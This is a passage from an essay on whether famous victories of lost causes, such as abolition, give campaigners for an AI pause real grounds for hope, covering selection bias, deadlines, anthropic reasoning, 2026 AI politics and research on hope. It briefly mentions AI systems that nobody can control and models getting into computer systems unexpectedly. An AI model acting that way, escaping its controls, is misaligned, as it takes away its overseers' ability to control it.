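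### Did those protesters face opponents like these?

A critic replied that none of the protesters had faced corporations able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that no government had seen these technologies as uniquely important for keeping up with its rivals. The critic thought AI was more like the railways. The researcher answered that companies' actual spending matters more than what they could spend. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, which the researcher thought was probably more than AI companies were spending. On strategic importance, the researcher noted that some Swedish politicians had considered nuclear weapons vital and that Reagan's security advisers had resisted arms control, but accepted that AI might matter more to governments than either.

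The critic's point about money has become stronger since then. The researcher took some comfort in the AI companies' small size, valuing OpenAI at about $30 billion and Anthropic at about $5 billion. By autumn 2025, investors valued them at $500 billion and $183 billion. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, spring 2026). That is roughly what the biotechnology industry spent over five years.

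Some of the campaigns also count as victories even though they succeeded only in certain countries. Europe grows about 0.1 million hectares of genetically modified crops, while the United States grows more than 70 million. Germany closed its reactors while other countries built new ones. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, a pause in Europe alone would achieve little. People had also used nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops before turning against them. Geoengineering is the only case on the list where opponents stopped a technology before anyone had used it, which is what PauseAI wants for the most powerful systems.

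AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has been collecting similar cases on a page called *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, where worries about harm to other people outweighed a large incentive to go ahead. The group has investigated three. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Resistance to nuclear power costs some countries $1 billion to $10 billion a year and causes thousands of deaths. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have shortened the Covid pandemic. The page also lists cases the group has not yet examined, such as fracking, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

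AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives most of the credit to social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose much more than the fine. Scientists are especially influential while a field is young. Few would study geoengineering until the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo. The number of papers then grew more than twentyfold in two years.

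AI Impacts doubts that this will work as well for AI, which already employs a great many researchers. An inspector can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. AI Impacts also questions its own cases. Society would have gained trillions of dollars from some of these technologies, but it isn't clear that any one company or government could have kept much of the gain. If none could, none had a strong incentive to develop them, whereas AI companies plainly expect to keep much of the gain from AI.

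These lists disprove the claim that nobody has ever refused a valuable technology. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the cases in both were chosen for their outcome.

### The deadline

Abolitionists lost a vote in 1791 and tried again the next year, but campaigners for a pause in AI development may not get another chance. If AI companies are a few years from building systems that nobody can control, a treaty in 2060 would come too late.

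So it matters how long the famous victories took. That depends on when you count each effort as starting, and the table below gives a late and an early starting point for the precedents campaigners cite most.

| Victory | Late starting point | Years | Early starting point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on the slave trade, 1807 | London committee, 1787 | 20 | Quaker petition to Parliament, 1783 | 24 |
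| American emancipation, 1865 | American Anti-Slavery Society, 1833 | 32 | Philadelphia's anti-slavery society, 1775 | 90 |
| First votes for British women, 1918 | Suffragettes' union, 1903 | 15 | First mass petition, 1866 | 52 |
| Civil Rights Act, 1964 | Montgomery bus boycott, 1955 | 9 | Founding of the NAACP, 1909 | 55 |
| Solidarity's election victory, 1989 | Founding of the union, 1980 | 9 | Workers' Defence Committee, 1976 | 13 |
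| Czechoslovak revolution, 1989 | Charter 77, 1977 | 12 | Prague Spring, 1968 | 21 |
| Same-sex marriage across the United States, 2015 | Freedom to Marry, 2003 | 12 | Stonewall, 1969 | 46 |

All seven took more than five years. Two took less than ten years counting from the later starting point, and none did counting from the earlier one. The only quick success among the precedents on Miller's list is the British ban on the XL Bully, a dog breed, which campaigners won in about a year against the breed's owners.

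Some victories come quickly, as Pauline Sabin's did. Several charities launched the campaign to ban landmines in 1992, and it got its treaty in 1997. The usual lists of precedents leave out such cases, so the table probably makes victories look slower than they are. But anyone who cites these seven causes as precedents also has to accept how long they took.

PauseAI began in 2023. *Have we already lost?* says that nobody can rule out the nearly complete automation of programming by 2028. If that were the deadline, the movement would have had five years. The invented cause from the discussion of unresolved cases, with a 0.25 percent chance of winning each year, has a 22 percent chance of winning within a century, but only 2.5 percent within ten years and 1.2 percent within five. A ten-year deadline therefore removes almost nine-tenths of its chance of winning within a century.

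The deadline also removes most of the value of persistence, since outlasting a defeat helps only if there is time left afterwards. When the deadline is short, a movement does better if it is already organised when an opening appears. German anti-nuclear groups, for example, had been active since the 1970s when the Fukushima accident created an opening.

Assuming a constant yearly chance is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI becomes more prominent as it improves, and a cause may have much better odds in a year when everyone is talking about it. The deadline is also unknown. A campaigner who thinks it is equally likely to be 5 or 30 years away should average the two results, which gives the invented cause about 4 percent. A modest success could also postpone the deadline. A pause that lasted 14 years, as Prohibition did, would fail as a permanent policy but might allow enough time for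 the technical work.

### "Humanity has always pulled through"

For the third kind of winning, no catastrophe for whatever reason, people often appeal to a different record, the many failed predictions that the world would end. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks fears of human extinction are misplaced, argued in a 2023 debate that people had also been wrong to fear writing, the printing press and trains. His examples all turned out to be safe enough, so this is survivorship bias in the other direction. Such lists leave out warnings that proved right, such as the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson's in 1925 that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public.

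If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. This creates an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, by Cold Button Issues, applies the idea to failed prophecies. It concludes that the record of survival shouldn't reassure people alive today, because they would find that record unbroken whether the risk had been low or very high.

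The idea comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who argued that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes happen if they rely on the past, at least when the catastrophes would have prevented observers from existing. Imagine a planet where each period brings a supervolcanic eruption with probability *P*, and life survives an eruption with probability *Q*. Given that life survived a period, the chance that it contained an eruption is

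*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If the chance of an eruption in any period is one half and the chance of surviving one is one tenth, survivors looking back would typically find an eruption in one period out of 11. The true rate is 5.5 times as high. If no eruption were survivable, they would find none, whatever the true rate.

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He thinks it leaves out the evidence of survival itself, since life is much more likely to last for many periods if eruptions are rare.

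For example, suppose survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, and the only possible rates are 1 in 2 and 1 in 11.

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The low one, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | The high one, by about 4 to 1 |
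| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | The low one, by about 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and his colleagues were right about the second row, but the survivors know both facts. Multiplied together, they favour the low rate by 72 to 1. Someone who got one head in 11 coin flips would find exactly the same ratio in favour of a one-in-11 chance of heads over an even chance. The danger of dying out therefore no longer affects the calculation.

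Thomas makes the same point with an observer on Mars, who faces no volcanoes and could have watched life on Earth end. She and her counterpart on Earth know the same facts about the eruptions, so Thomas thinks they should draw the same conclusion, even though only she could have seen a different result. He argues against the comparison with survivorship bias by imagining a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. Their ages are no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found such people anyway. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people at random and all had reached 100, the diet would look very good. Thomas thinks humanity's survival can be much more like the second sample, while people who think it proves nothing treat it like the first.

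Thomas's argument depends on a view about how people should reason when they don't know which observer they are, and he expects others to dispute that view. A commenter on the Cold Button Issues post reached the same result using an example with a biased coin and a tile that somebody might paint red. The post's defenders never explained why being alive should count differently from seeing an unpainted tile, so Thomas's argument seems stronger than theirs.

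If he is right, the absence of nuclear war is real evidence about the risk. The United States and the Soviet Union have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 5 percent, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since then would have been 2 percent. At 1 percent a year it would have been 46 percent, so the record favours the lower figure by about 24 to 1. The record favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only 2 to 1, and even 1 percent a year would be alarming. The selection effect is weak here anyway, because many people would probably survive a nuclear war and be able to study it.

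None of this gives much comfort about AI. Humans have survived about 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes, which is strong evidence that natural disasters rarely wipe out a species like ours. However, they have never lived alongside machines more capable than themselves. Thomas's reply shows that a good record counts as evidence, but only about the dangers it covers.

### The evidence from 2026

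Events in 2026 bear on a pause far more directly than abolition does, and they point both ways.

The American public dislikes AI. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction ranked last among people's worries about AI in every part of the population. A San Francisco march in March 2026 against the race to build more powerful AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants AI safety advocates to ally with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres, but the commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would drop extinction from its demands and damage the experts' credibility.

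In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The ability to slow down is less than a pause, but Elmore's Berkeley experts would probably not have predicted the letter when she began organising.

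On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the White House. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

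American states have gone further. California's governor vetoed an ambitious safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, although the public broadly supported it. A year later he signed a milder bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar law. None of these measures would stop a company from training a more powerful model.

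METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in March 2025 that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete was growing exponentially, and the trend held or sped up over the following year. Faster progress gives every political campaign less time, including those that are gaining support.

*Have we already lost?* gives a gloomy account of the political side. Its writer helped propose the conditional promises central to the 2024 plan, and now thinks such promises are unlikely to hold. Most companies adopted weaker versions than Anthropic's, and Anthropic then loosened its own. The writer also describes the Trump administration as openly opposed to "AI Safety". Five months later the same administration announced an accord on safety teams and auditors, so that reason for despair already needs revising, though perhaps not by much.

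The second essay reports that the most ambitious technical research programmes have largely not succeeded, including attempts to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings. The next part, *Have we already lost?*, reports that as of April, improvised methods of training and monitoring had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people had expected. The essays answer no to their title question, and they do not use abolition to support that answer.

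### Weighing a story against the news

Suppose a listener starts with a 5 percent estimate, or odds of 1 to 19, that a binding international agreement to slow AI development will be reached by 2030. The probabilities below are invented to show how differently two kinds of evidence affect that estimate.

She first hears a speech about abolition. The speaker chose the story from a pool of 200 lost causes, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.15, as calculated earlier. That figure is generous because it was calculated for lost causes in general. Her estimate rises from 5 to 5.7 percent.

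She then learns about the employees' letter. She thinks such a letter had a 60 percent chance of appearing by now if the world is heading for an agreement, and a 15 percent chance if it is not. That ratio of 4 raises her original estimate of 5 percent to about 17 percent. The speaker would need about ten separate stories, each from its own pool of 200 causes, to move her as far.

The accord and the vice president's remarks lower her estimate to 9.5 percent. She thinks a government is half as likely to prefer voluntary pledges if the world is heading for a binding agreement as it is otherwise. Adding the abolition story at the end would raise her estimate to 10.8 percent.

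The letter is stronger evidence than an inspiring victory from history because it might easily not have existed, whereas a speaker could have found such a victory whether the odds of success were good or bad. Campaigners can select their news too, by citing the letter and leaving out the accord's weaknesses, but a listener can look up the other events of one year much more easily than every forgotten cause in history. She should also avoid counting related events as separate evidence, since the letter, the accord and the state laws all partly reflect the same growing alarm about AI.

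We still can't tell from the news which reference class was right. Together, the letter and the government's reluctance doubled her odds. Someone starting at 1 percent, by treating a pause like an attempted revolution, would now be at about 2 percent, and someone starting at 16 percent, based on the more favorable Wikipedia sample, would be at about 28 percent.

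## Past victories as encouragement

In the last example, a speech about abolition raised the listener's estimate from 5 to 5.7 percent. The speaker might not mind such a small increase, because people usually tell these stories to keep others working. A story can be weak evidence about the odds and still help someone through a bad year. Psychologists have run experiments on whether hope makes people act, though few of those experiments involve history. Even if the stories help, a speaker who knows how little they show may be misleading her audience.

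### Does hope make people act?

Researchers who study protest have mostly measured efficacy, the sense that one can influence events. Anspach and Draguljic (2025), in *Efficacy and Action*, cite studies from several decades and cultures in which people with this sense were more likely than fatalists to join collective action. Hope, by contrast, is a feeling about the goal. According to *Hope* (2024), a review of research on hope in groups, people feel hope about goals that matter more to them and seem less likely than those they feel optimistic about. So a person can be hopeful about a lost cause without being optimistic.

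Smadar Cohen-Chen and Martijn van Zomeren asked what happens when people see little hope of change. Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action* summarises their three experiments. They set the first in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict because hopes of peace were low. They had 103 Israelis read a text arguing either that their group could bring about change by acting together or that it could not. Which text people read did not affect how willing they were to act.

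The other two experiments varied hope as well. The researchers told 196 people in Britain that reversing the privatisation of the health service was either possible or impossible, and that the public either did or did not have the power to bring about change. They ran a similar experiment on gun control with 249 American liberals, soon after the Las Vegas mass shooting of October 2017. In both experiments, hearing that the group was powerful made people more willing to act only if they had also heard that change was possible.

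This is probably the best argument for telling people about abolition. Someone who thinks her cause can't win may ignore every appeal to join, and hearing about a single past victory might be enough to change that. But these experiments had only about 50 or 60 people in each group, and they measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

A larger set of experiments on climate change was less encouraging. In *Is hope good for motivating collective action in the context of climate change?*, Van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen (2019) told some of their 1,020 American participants that the world could meet its climate targets and others that this was nearly impossible. In the first of three experiments, with 288 people, the good news raised hope from 4.16 to 4.43 on a six-point scale, or about 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). It did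 not detectably raise their willingness to protest or their belief in the group's power, and the other two experiments showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that hope about a problem this large mainly helps people manage their feelings.

Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt (2019), in *Against the odds*, studied people's support for climate action when success looks unlikely. They found that people with a strong personal stake in the outcome become much more hopeful as soon as success is possible, even if it is still improbable, while people with less at stake do not. In their second study, hope among people with a strong stake depended on whether success was possible, not on how probable it was, and more hopeful people supported climate action more.

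If that holds for other causes, a committed campaigner can get much of the hope she needs from the true statement that her cause has some chance. The two teams may have reached different conclusions about action because Bury and colleagues studied committed people, while van Zomeren and colleagues recruited ordinary paid survey-takers. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly.

### Showing people a victory

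No published experiment seems to have told some people that an earlier generation's lost cause eventually won, told others that one failed, and then compared their willingness to act. A project described by the Carsey-Wolf Center at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came fairly close. It planned to show people a mock news article about parallels between Black Lives Matter and the civil rights movement. But that would compare a famous victory with no history at all, when the relevant comparison is with a defeat.

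Three other experiments used recent victories. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 short messages or exercises, or to none. One message described the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, as very successful because it had helped advance climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The message also said that taking action would make readers happier and connect them with other people.

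This message raised public advocacy, such as sharing a video or promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points (0.30 standard deviations). It raised political advocacy, such as signing a petition, by 6 points (0.16 standard deviations). Those were the largest gains on both measures, but a message about keeping America's natural wonders pure and sacred, which cited no victory, did about as well. Other messages did best at getting people to actually write a letter to their representative or donate money.

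Follow-up experiments suggested that belief in the group's power and the promise of good feelings both contributed, so the victory does not account for the whole effect. It is also unclear how long the effect lasted, because only a quarter of participants replied when Goldwert and colleagues contacted everyone again two weeks later. Even two weeks is short compared with the decades that a campaigner may have to keep going. The victory was also partly undone in July 2025, when Congress phased out many of the clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, so an accurate version of the message would now be less encouraging.

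Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tried 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. According to Linköping University (2024), whose researchers took part, one group read examples of collective action that had solved environmental problems. The examples raised some people's belief in climate change and support for climate policy, though the experiment's effects were generally small. The researchers also offered everyone a tedious screening task that paid for real trees. None of the 11 approaches made people do more of it, and several made them do less, perhaps because the reading had used up their patience. After the researchers allowed for reading time, five approaches seemed to help, but the examples of successful collective action did not.

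Only one of the three studies, *When social movements fail or succeed* (2023), compared success with failure. Psychologists recruited 388 students in Chile who identified with the country's student movement and gave them different reports on how it was doing. Those who read that it had succeeded rated its power to achieve its goals at 4.05 out of 5, compared with 3.73 among those who read that it had failed and 3.79 in a control group. But their willingness to take part in ordinary activities such as meetings was 6.33 out of 9 after news of success and 6.05 in both other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 169 students and an invented clean-air campaign, also found no reliable effect of success.

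The Chilean result does not prove that success stories are useless. With about 145 people in each of the two main groups, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the effect Goldwert and colleagues found for either kind of advocacy. After news of failure, students already active in the movement seemed to become more willing to act and inactive students less willing, but the researchers caution that they had too few participants to be sure.

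The missing experiment would not be hard to run. One group would read about abolition, another about an equally long and brave campaign that lost, and a third about something unrelated. A month later, the researchers would count how many people in each group had come to a meeting. Detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations would take roughly 600 people per group.

### False hope

The psychologists Janet Polivy and Peter Herman described a cycle of false hope in *If at First You Don't Succeed* (2002). People who try to lose weight or break a habit often expect the change to be quicker, easier, larger and more rewarding than it will be. Deciding to change feels good in itself. When they fail, they blame their lack of effort or the particular diet, seldom their expectations, and soon try again with the same expectations.

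Polivy and Herman were writing about individuals, but a movement could get into the same cycle. If its members believe that persistence wins, they can blame every defeat on too little persistence. They can even compare this year's defeat to Parliament's 1791 vote against abolishing the slave trade, and expect a victory like the one in 1807.

Yet the British abolitionists changed tactics during those 16 years. In 1806 they backed a narrower bill, largely the idea of the lawyer James Stephen, which stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Ministers presented it as a way to hurt Britain's enemies in the war, and it passed with little opposition. It ended a large part of the trade and made the general ban easier to pass the next year. A speaker who says only that "they never gave up" leaves out this change of tactics, which is perhaps the most useful part of the story.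 British campaigners against vivisection also took heart from abolition, but after 150 years they have not won a ban.

The other risk is disappointment. Littlemore (2019), in *Better than hope*, argues that hope can protect people from despair for a while, then vanish suddenly past some critical point, causing great distress. He is making an argument rather than reporting data, but a campaigner who has promised victory by a certain date should probably worry about it. Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues (2022) report in *Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics* that a defeated movement may change course without giving up, which could be good or bad depending on the tactics.

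People also seem to want hope most when it is hardest to find. *The quest for hope* describes a survey of 429 Palestinians in the occupied West Bank, conducted at two points in time. When they faced setbacks, they wanted to feel hope, but only those who believed their group could bring about change felt it. If a campaigner's belief in her movement rests on a promise that it will win, a defeat is likely to damage that belief just when she needs it.

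### Hoping without expecting to win

Some philosophers think that hoping for something is just wanting it and believing it is possible but not certain. Luc Bovens argued in "The Value of Hope" (1999) that this leaves something out, because a hopeful person also spends time imagining the outcome. Two prisoners may both long for a pardon and both put the chance at 2 percent, but only the one who keeps picturing the journey home is hoping. On this view, she can hope as much as she likes and still believe the chance is 2 percent. Bovens also thinks hope has practical value, since it can help people accept a worthwhile gamble that they would otherwise refuse for fear of losing.

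Philip Pettit, in "Hope and Its Place in Mind" (2004), described a stronger kind of hope in which someone acts as if the outcome were likely without believing that it is. He compared this to precaution. A careful householder may plan as if a flood were coming even though she thinks it probably isn't. A campaigner who reconsidered her chances after every piece of news would find it hard to get anything done, so it makes sense for her to put the estimate aside while she works.

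An activist can safely act as if her cause will win when she is writing a leaflet or going to a meeting, but doing so is dangerous when she is choosing between two strategies or deciding whether to borrow against her house. For those decisions she needs to remember the realistic estimate of the cause's chances.

Václav Havel went further and separated hope from the odds of success. In interviews from 1985 and 1986, published in English as *Disturbing the Peace*, he defined hope as "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out". By then he had spent almost four years in prison and had no particular reason to expect a revolution.

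The remark is famous partly because a revolution later made Havel president, so survivorship bias affects quotations too. But his view does not depend on his having won. His fellow dissident Jan Patočka, a philosopher and one of the first spokesmen of Charter 77, held a similar view. He wrote in March 1977 that some things are worth suffering for, and died days later at 69, after long police interrogations, without having seen anything that looked like victory.

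Havel's idea works best for actions worthwhile in themselves, such as refusing to sign a lie. It works less well when the point of an action is its result. People on the slave ships would have gained nothing from a failed campaign, even one that made sense to its members. People trying to prevent a catastrophe, such as AI safety campaigners, can share Havel's attitude but still have to care a great deal about the outcome.

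### When to give up

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue in "Grit" (2019) that a person may reasonably demand more evidence before despairing of her own project than a neutral observer would. Evidence seldom dictates exactly when someone must change her mind, they argue, so everyone needs some policy about how much evidence to wait for. Anyone with a difficult long-term goal will run into discouraging evidence well before she succeeds, even if she is going to succeed. If she gave up as soon as the neutral observer did, she would rarely achieve anything hard.

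An invented example shows how far this goes. Suppose a cause is either winnable, with a 10 percent chance of victory each year, or not winnable at all, and that both are equally likely at the start. Each year without a victory should lower the probability that it is winnable:

| Years without a victory | Probability that the cause is winnable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 26% |
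| 20 | 11% |
| 30 | 4% |

A campaigner who ignores the first few bad years is only slightly wrong and avoids agonising over small changes. If she still puts the chance of success at 50% after 20 years, Morton and Paul's argument doesn't support her, because they allow a high bar for changing one's mind only if evidence could meet it. She could guard against this by writing down at the start what would make her stop or try something else.

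Their argument also doesn't justify starting with an inflated estimate. It concerns how to respond to bad news, so a campaigner who based her first estimate on a handful of famous victories has a mistake to correct before the question of grit arises. Their reasoning fits a novelist or an athlete better than a member of a movement, because much of what a novelist achieves depends on her own effort. One campaigner's determination usually changes a movement's chances very little, though the determination of all its members together may matter a lot.

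### A small chance can be enough

Campaigning may be worthwhile even when the odds are poor. Suppose 200 people could spend ten years campaigning for a ban that would save 100,000 lives, and their work would raise its chance of passing by one percentage point. On average, they would save 1,000 lives, or five each. Their work would very probably save no one, but it would still be worth more than work that would certainly save 200 lives in total.

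The table also includes a more modest campaign, and the estimate the 200 might make if an inspiring speech left them five times as hopeful about the full ban.

| How 200 people spend ten years | Chance that their work makes the difference | Lives saved if it does | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical charity | 100% | 200 | 200 |
| Campaign for a full ban | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Campaign for a partial ban | 4% | 40,000 | 1,600 |
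| Campaign for a full ban, after the speech | 5% (really 1%) | 100,000 | 5,000 (really 1,000) |

Campaigning was already better than the charity on the true figure, so they did not need the speech to choose it. But the speech changed which campaign they chose. They now think the full ban is about three times as good as the partial one, although the partial one would save 600 more lives on average. False hope can therefore lead people to save fewer lives even when they were right to get involved.

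Small chances of harm count in the same way. If the campaign for a full ban also had a 1 percent chance of provoking a backlash that led to 120,000 deaths, it would do more harm than good on average. Stories about famous victories rarely mention this risk, because the movements they describe did not end in a backlash.

Some people will reasonably object that averages are little comfort to someone who has given up ten years and changed nothing. The argument from averages also weakens as the chance of success gets smaller, because hardly anyone can tell a one in a billion chance from no chance. But people often act on chances of around 1 percent. An American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about that, and most Americans wear seat belts. Carol, the character who works hard on a plan she gives less than a 10 percent chance, is not making a mistake, and she doesn't need a higher estimate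 to justify her work.

### Encouragement by victory and by conduct

A campaigner may still need encouragement, and she can find it in Parliament's 1807 vote to abolish the slave trade or in Thomas Clarkson's tour of the slave ports, where he faced hostile sailors and merchants. Only the tour would still be encouraging if Parliament had voted the other way, because it would be just as admirable.

Using past victories as encouragement introduces survivorship bias, because the speaker chose the stories for their endings. A speaker can also encourage people by describing how others acted, whether or not they won. Examples include the Munich students who distributed leaflets and the thousands of Cherokee who signed a petition against their own expulsion. Including people who lost also gives a speaker far more stories to choose from.

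Speakers also choose examples of good conduct selectively, but this matters less. One example is enough to show that a person can behave well in a bad position, whereas a list of winners can't show that victory is likely.

The selection can still mislead her about how hard the campaign was. In 1794, exhausted and short of money, Clarkson left the campaign for about ten years and moved to the Lake District. Someone who hears only about his travels may feel ashamed when she gets tired. Knowing that he stopped, recovered and came back would probably do her more good.

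Some research suggests that people's motivation depends more on their commitments than on their forecasts. Among the 288 Americans in van Zomeren and colleagues' first experiment, willingness to act correlated at 0.52 (where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one) with moral conviction about climate change, but at only 0.19 with hope. In the Chilean experiment, how strongly students identified with the movement accounted for about 11 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in their willingness to take part in ordinary activities, while news of the movement's success or failure accounted for 0.2 percent.

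*With a little help from my friends*, a study of social support and climate engagement, cites a meta-analysis which found that hope about taking action was more robustly linked to action than hope about climate change in general. Short media messages may not be a good way to create hope about taking action, however. The young climate activists whom Nairn (2019) interviewed in New Zealand for *Learning from young people engaged in climate activism* said that hope came from doing things together. These findings don't prove that stories about admirable losers would motivate anyone, because being active may itself make people more committed and hopeful. But they fit the idea that campaigners can keep going without expecting to win.

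Taking encouragement from how people behaved is risky because people can behave bravely for a terrible cause. After the American Civil War, many white Southerners honoured the courage of Confederate soldiers while playing down the slavery they had fought to preserve. Their admiration did not depend on the Confederacy having won. This "Lost Cause" myth helped to make white supremacy respectable for generations. A listener therefore has to judge whether a cause was right before she admires how its supporters served it. Courage is also no evidence that a method works, so she has to find that out some other way.

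### Is it honest?

A speaker who tells the story of abolition accurately still misleads her audience if she knows they will conclude that their own cause will probably win, and lets them. Researchers who study negotiation call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

Telling listeners that an example is hand-picked may not be enough. In a study by Lifchits and colleagues, people betting on company founders knew their examples were hand-picked, and most of them followed them anyway. A speaker who wants to be honest should probably state the odds as well. She could say that most campaigns like hers fail, that she gives this one perhaps a one in twenty chance, and that she thinks it is worth doing anyway.

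This might lose her some supporters. The findings of Bury and colleagues suggest that committed people can stay hopeful when the odds are low, while people with less at stake may drift away. But she has the greatest duty to be frank with people she is asking to leave a career or risk arrest, since they will lose much more than someone who signs a petition if she is wrong.

A campaigner who reads a biography of Clarkson to cheer herself up deceives nobody else, but she may deceive herself if she concludes from his persistence that her own campaign will win. That mistake matters most when she next has to choose a strategy or ask someone to join her.
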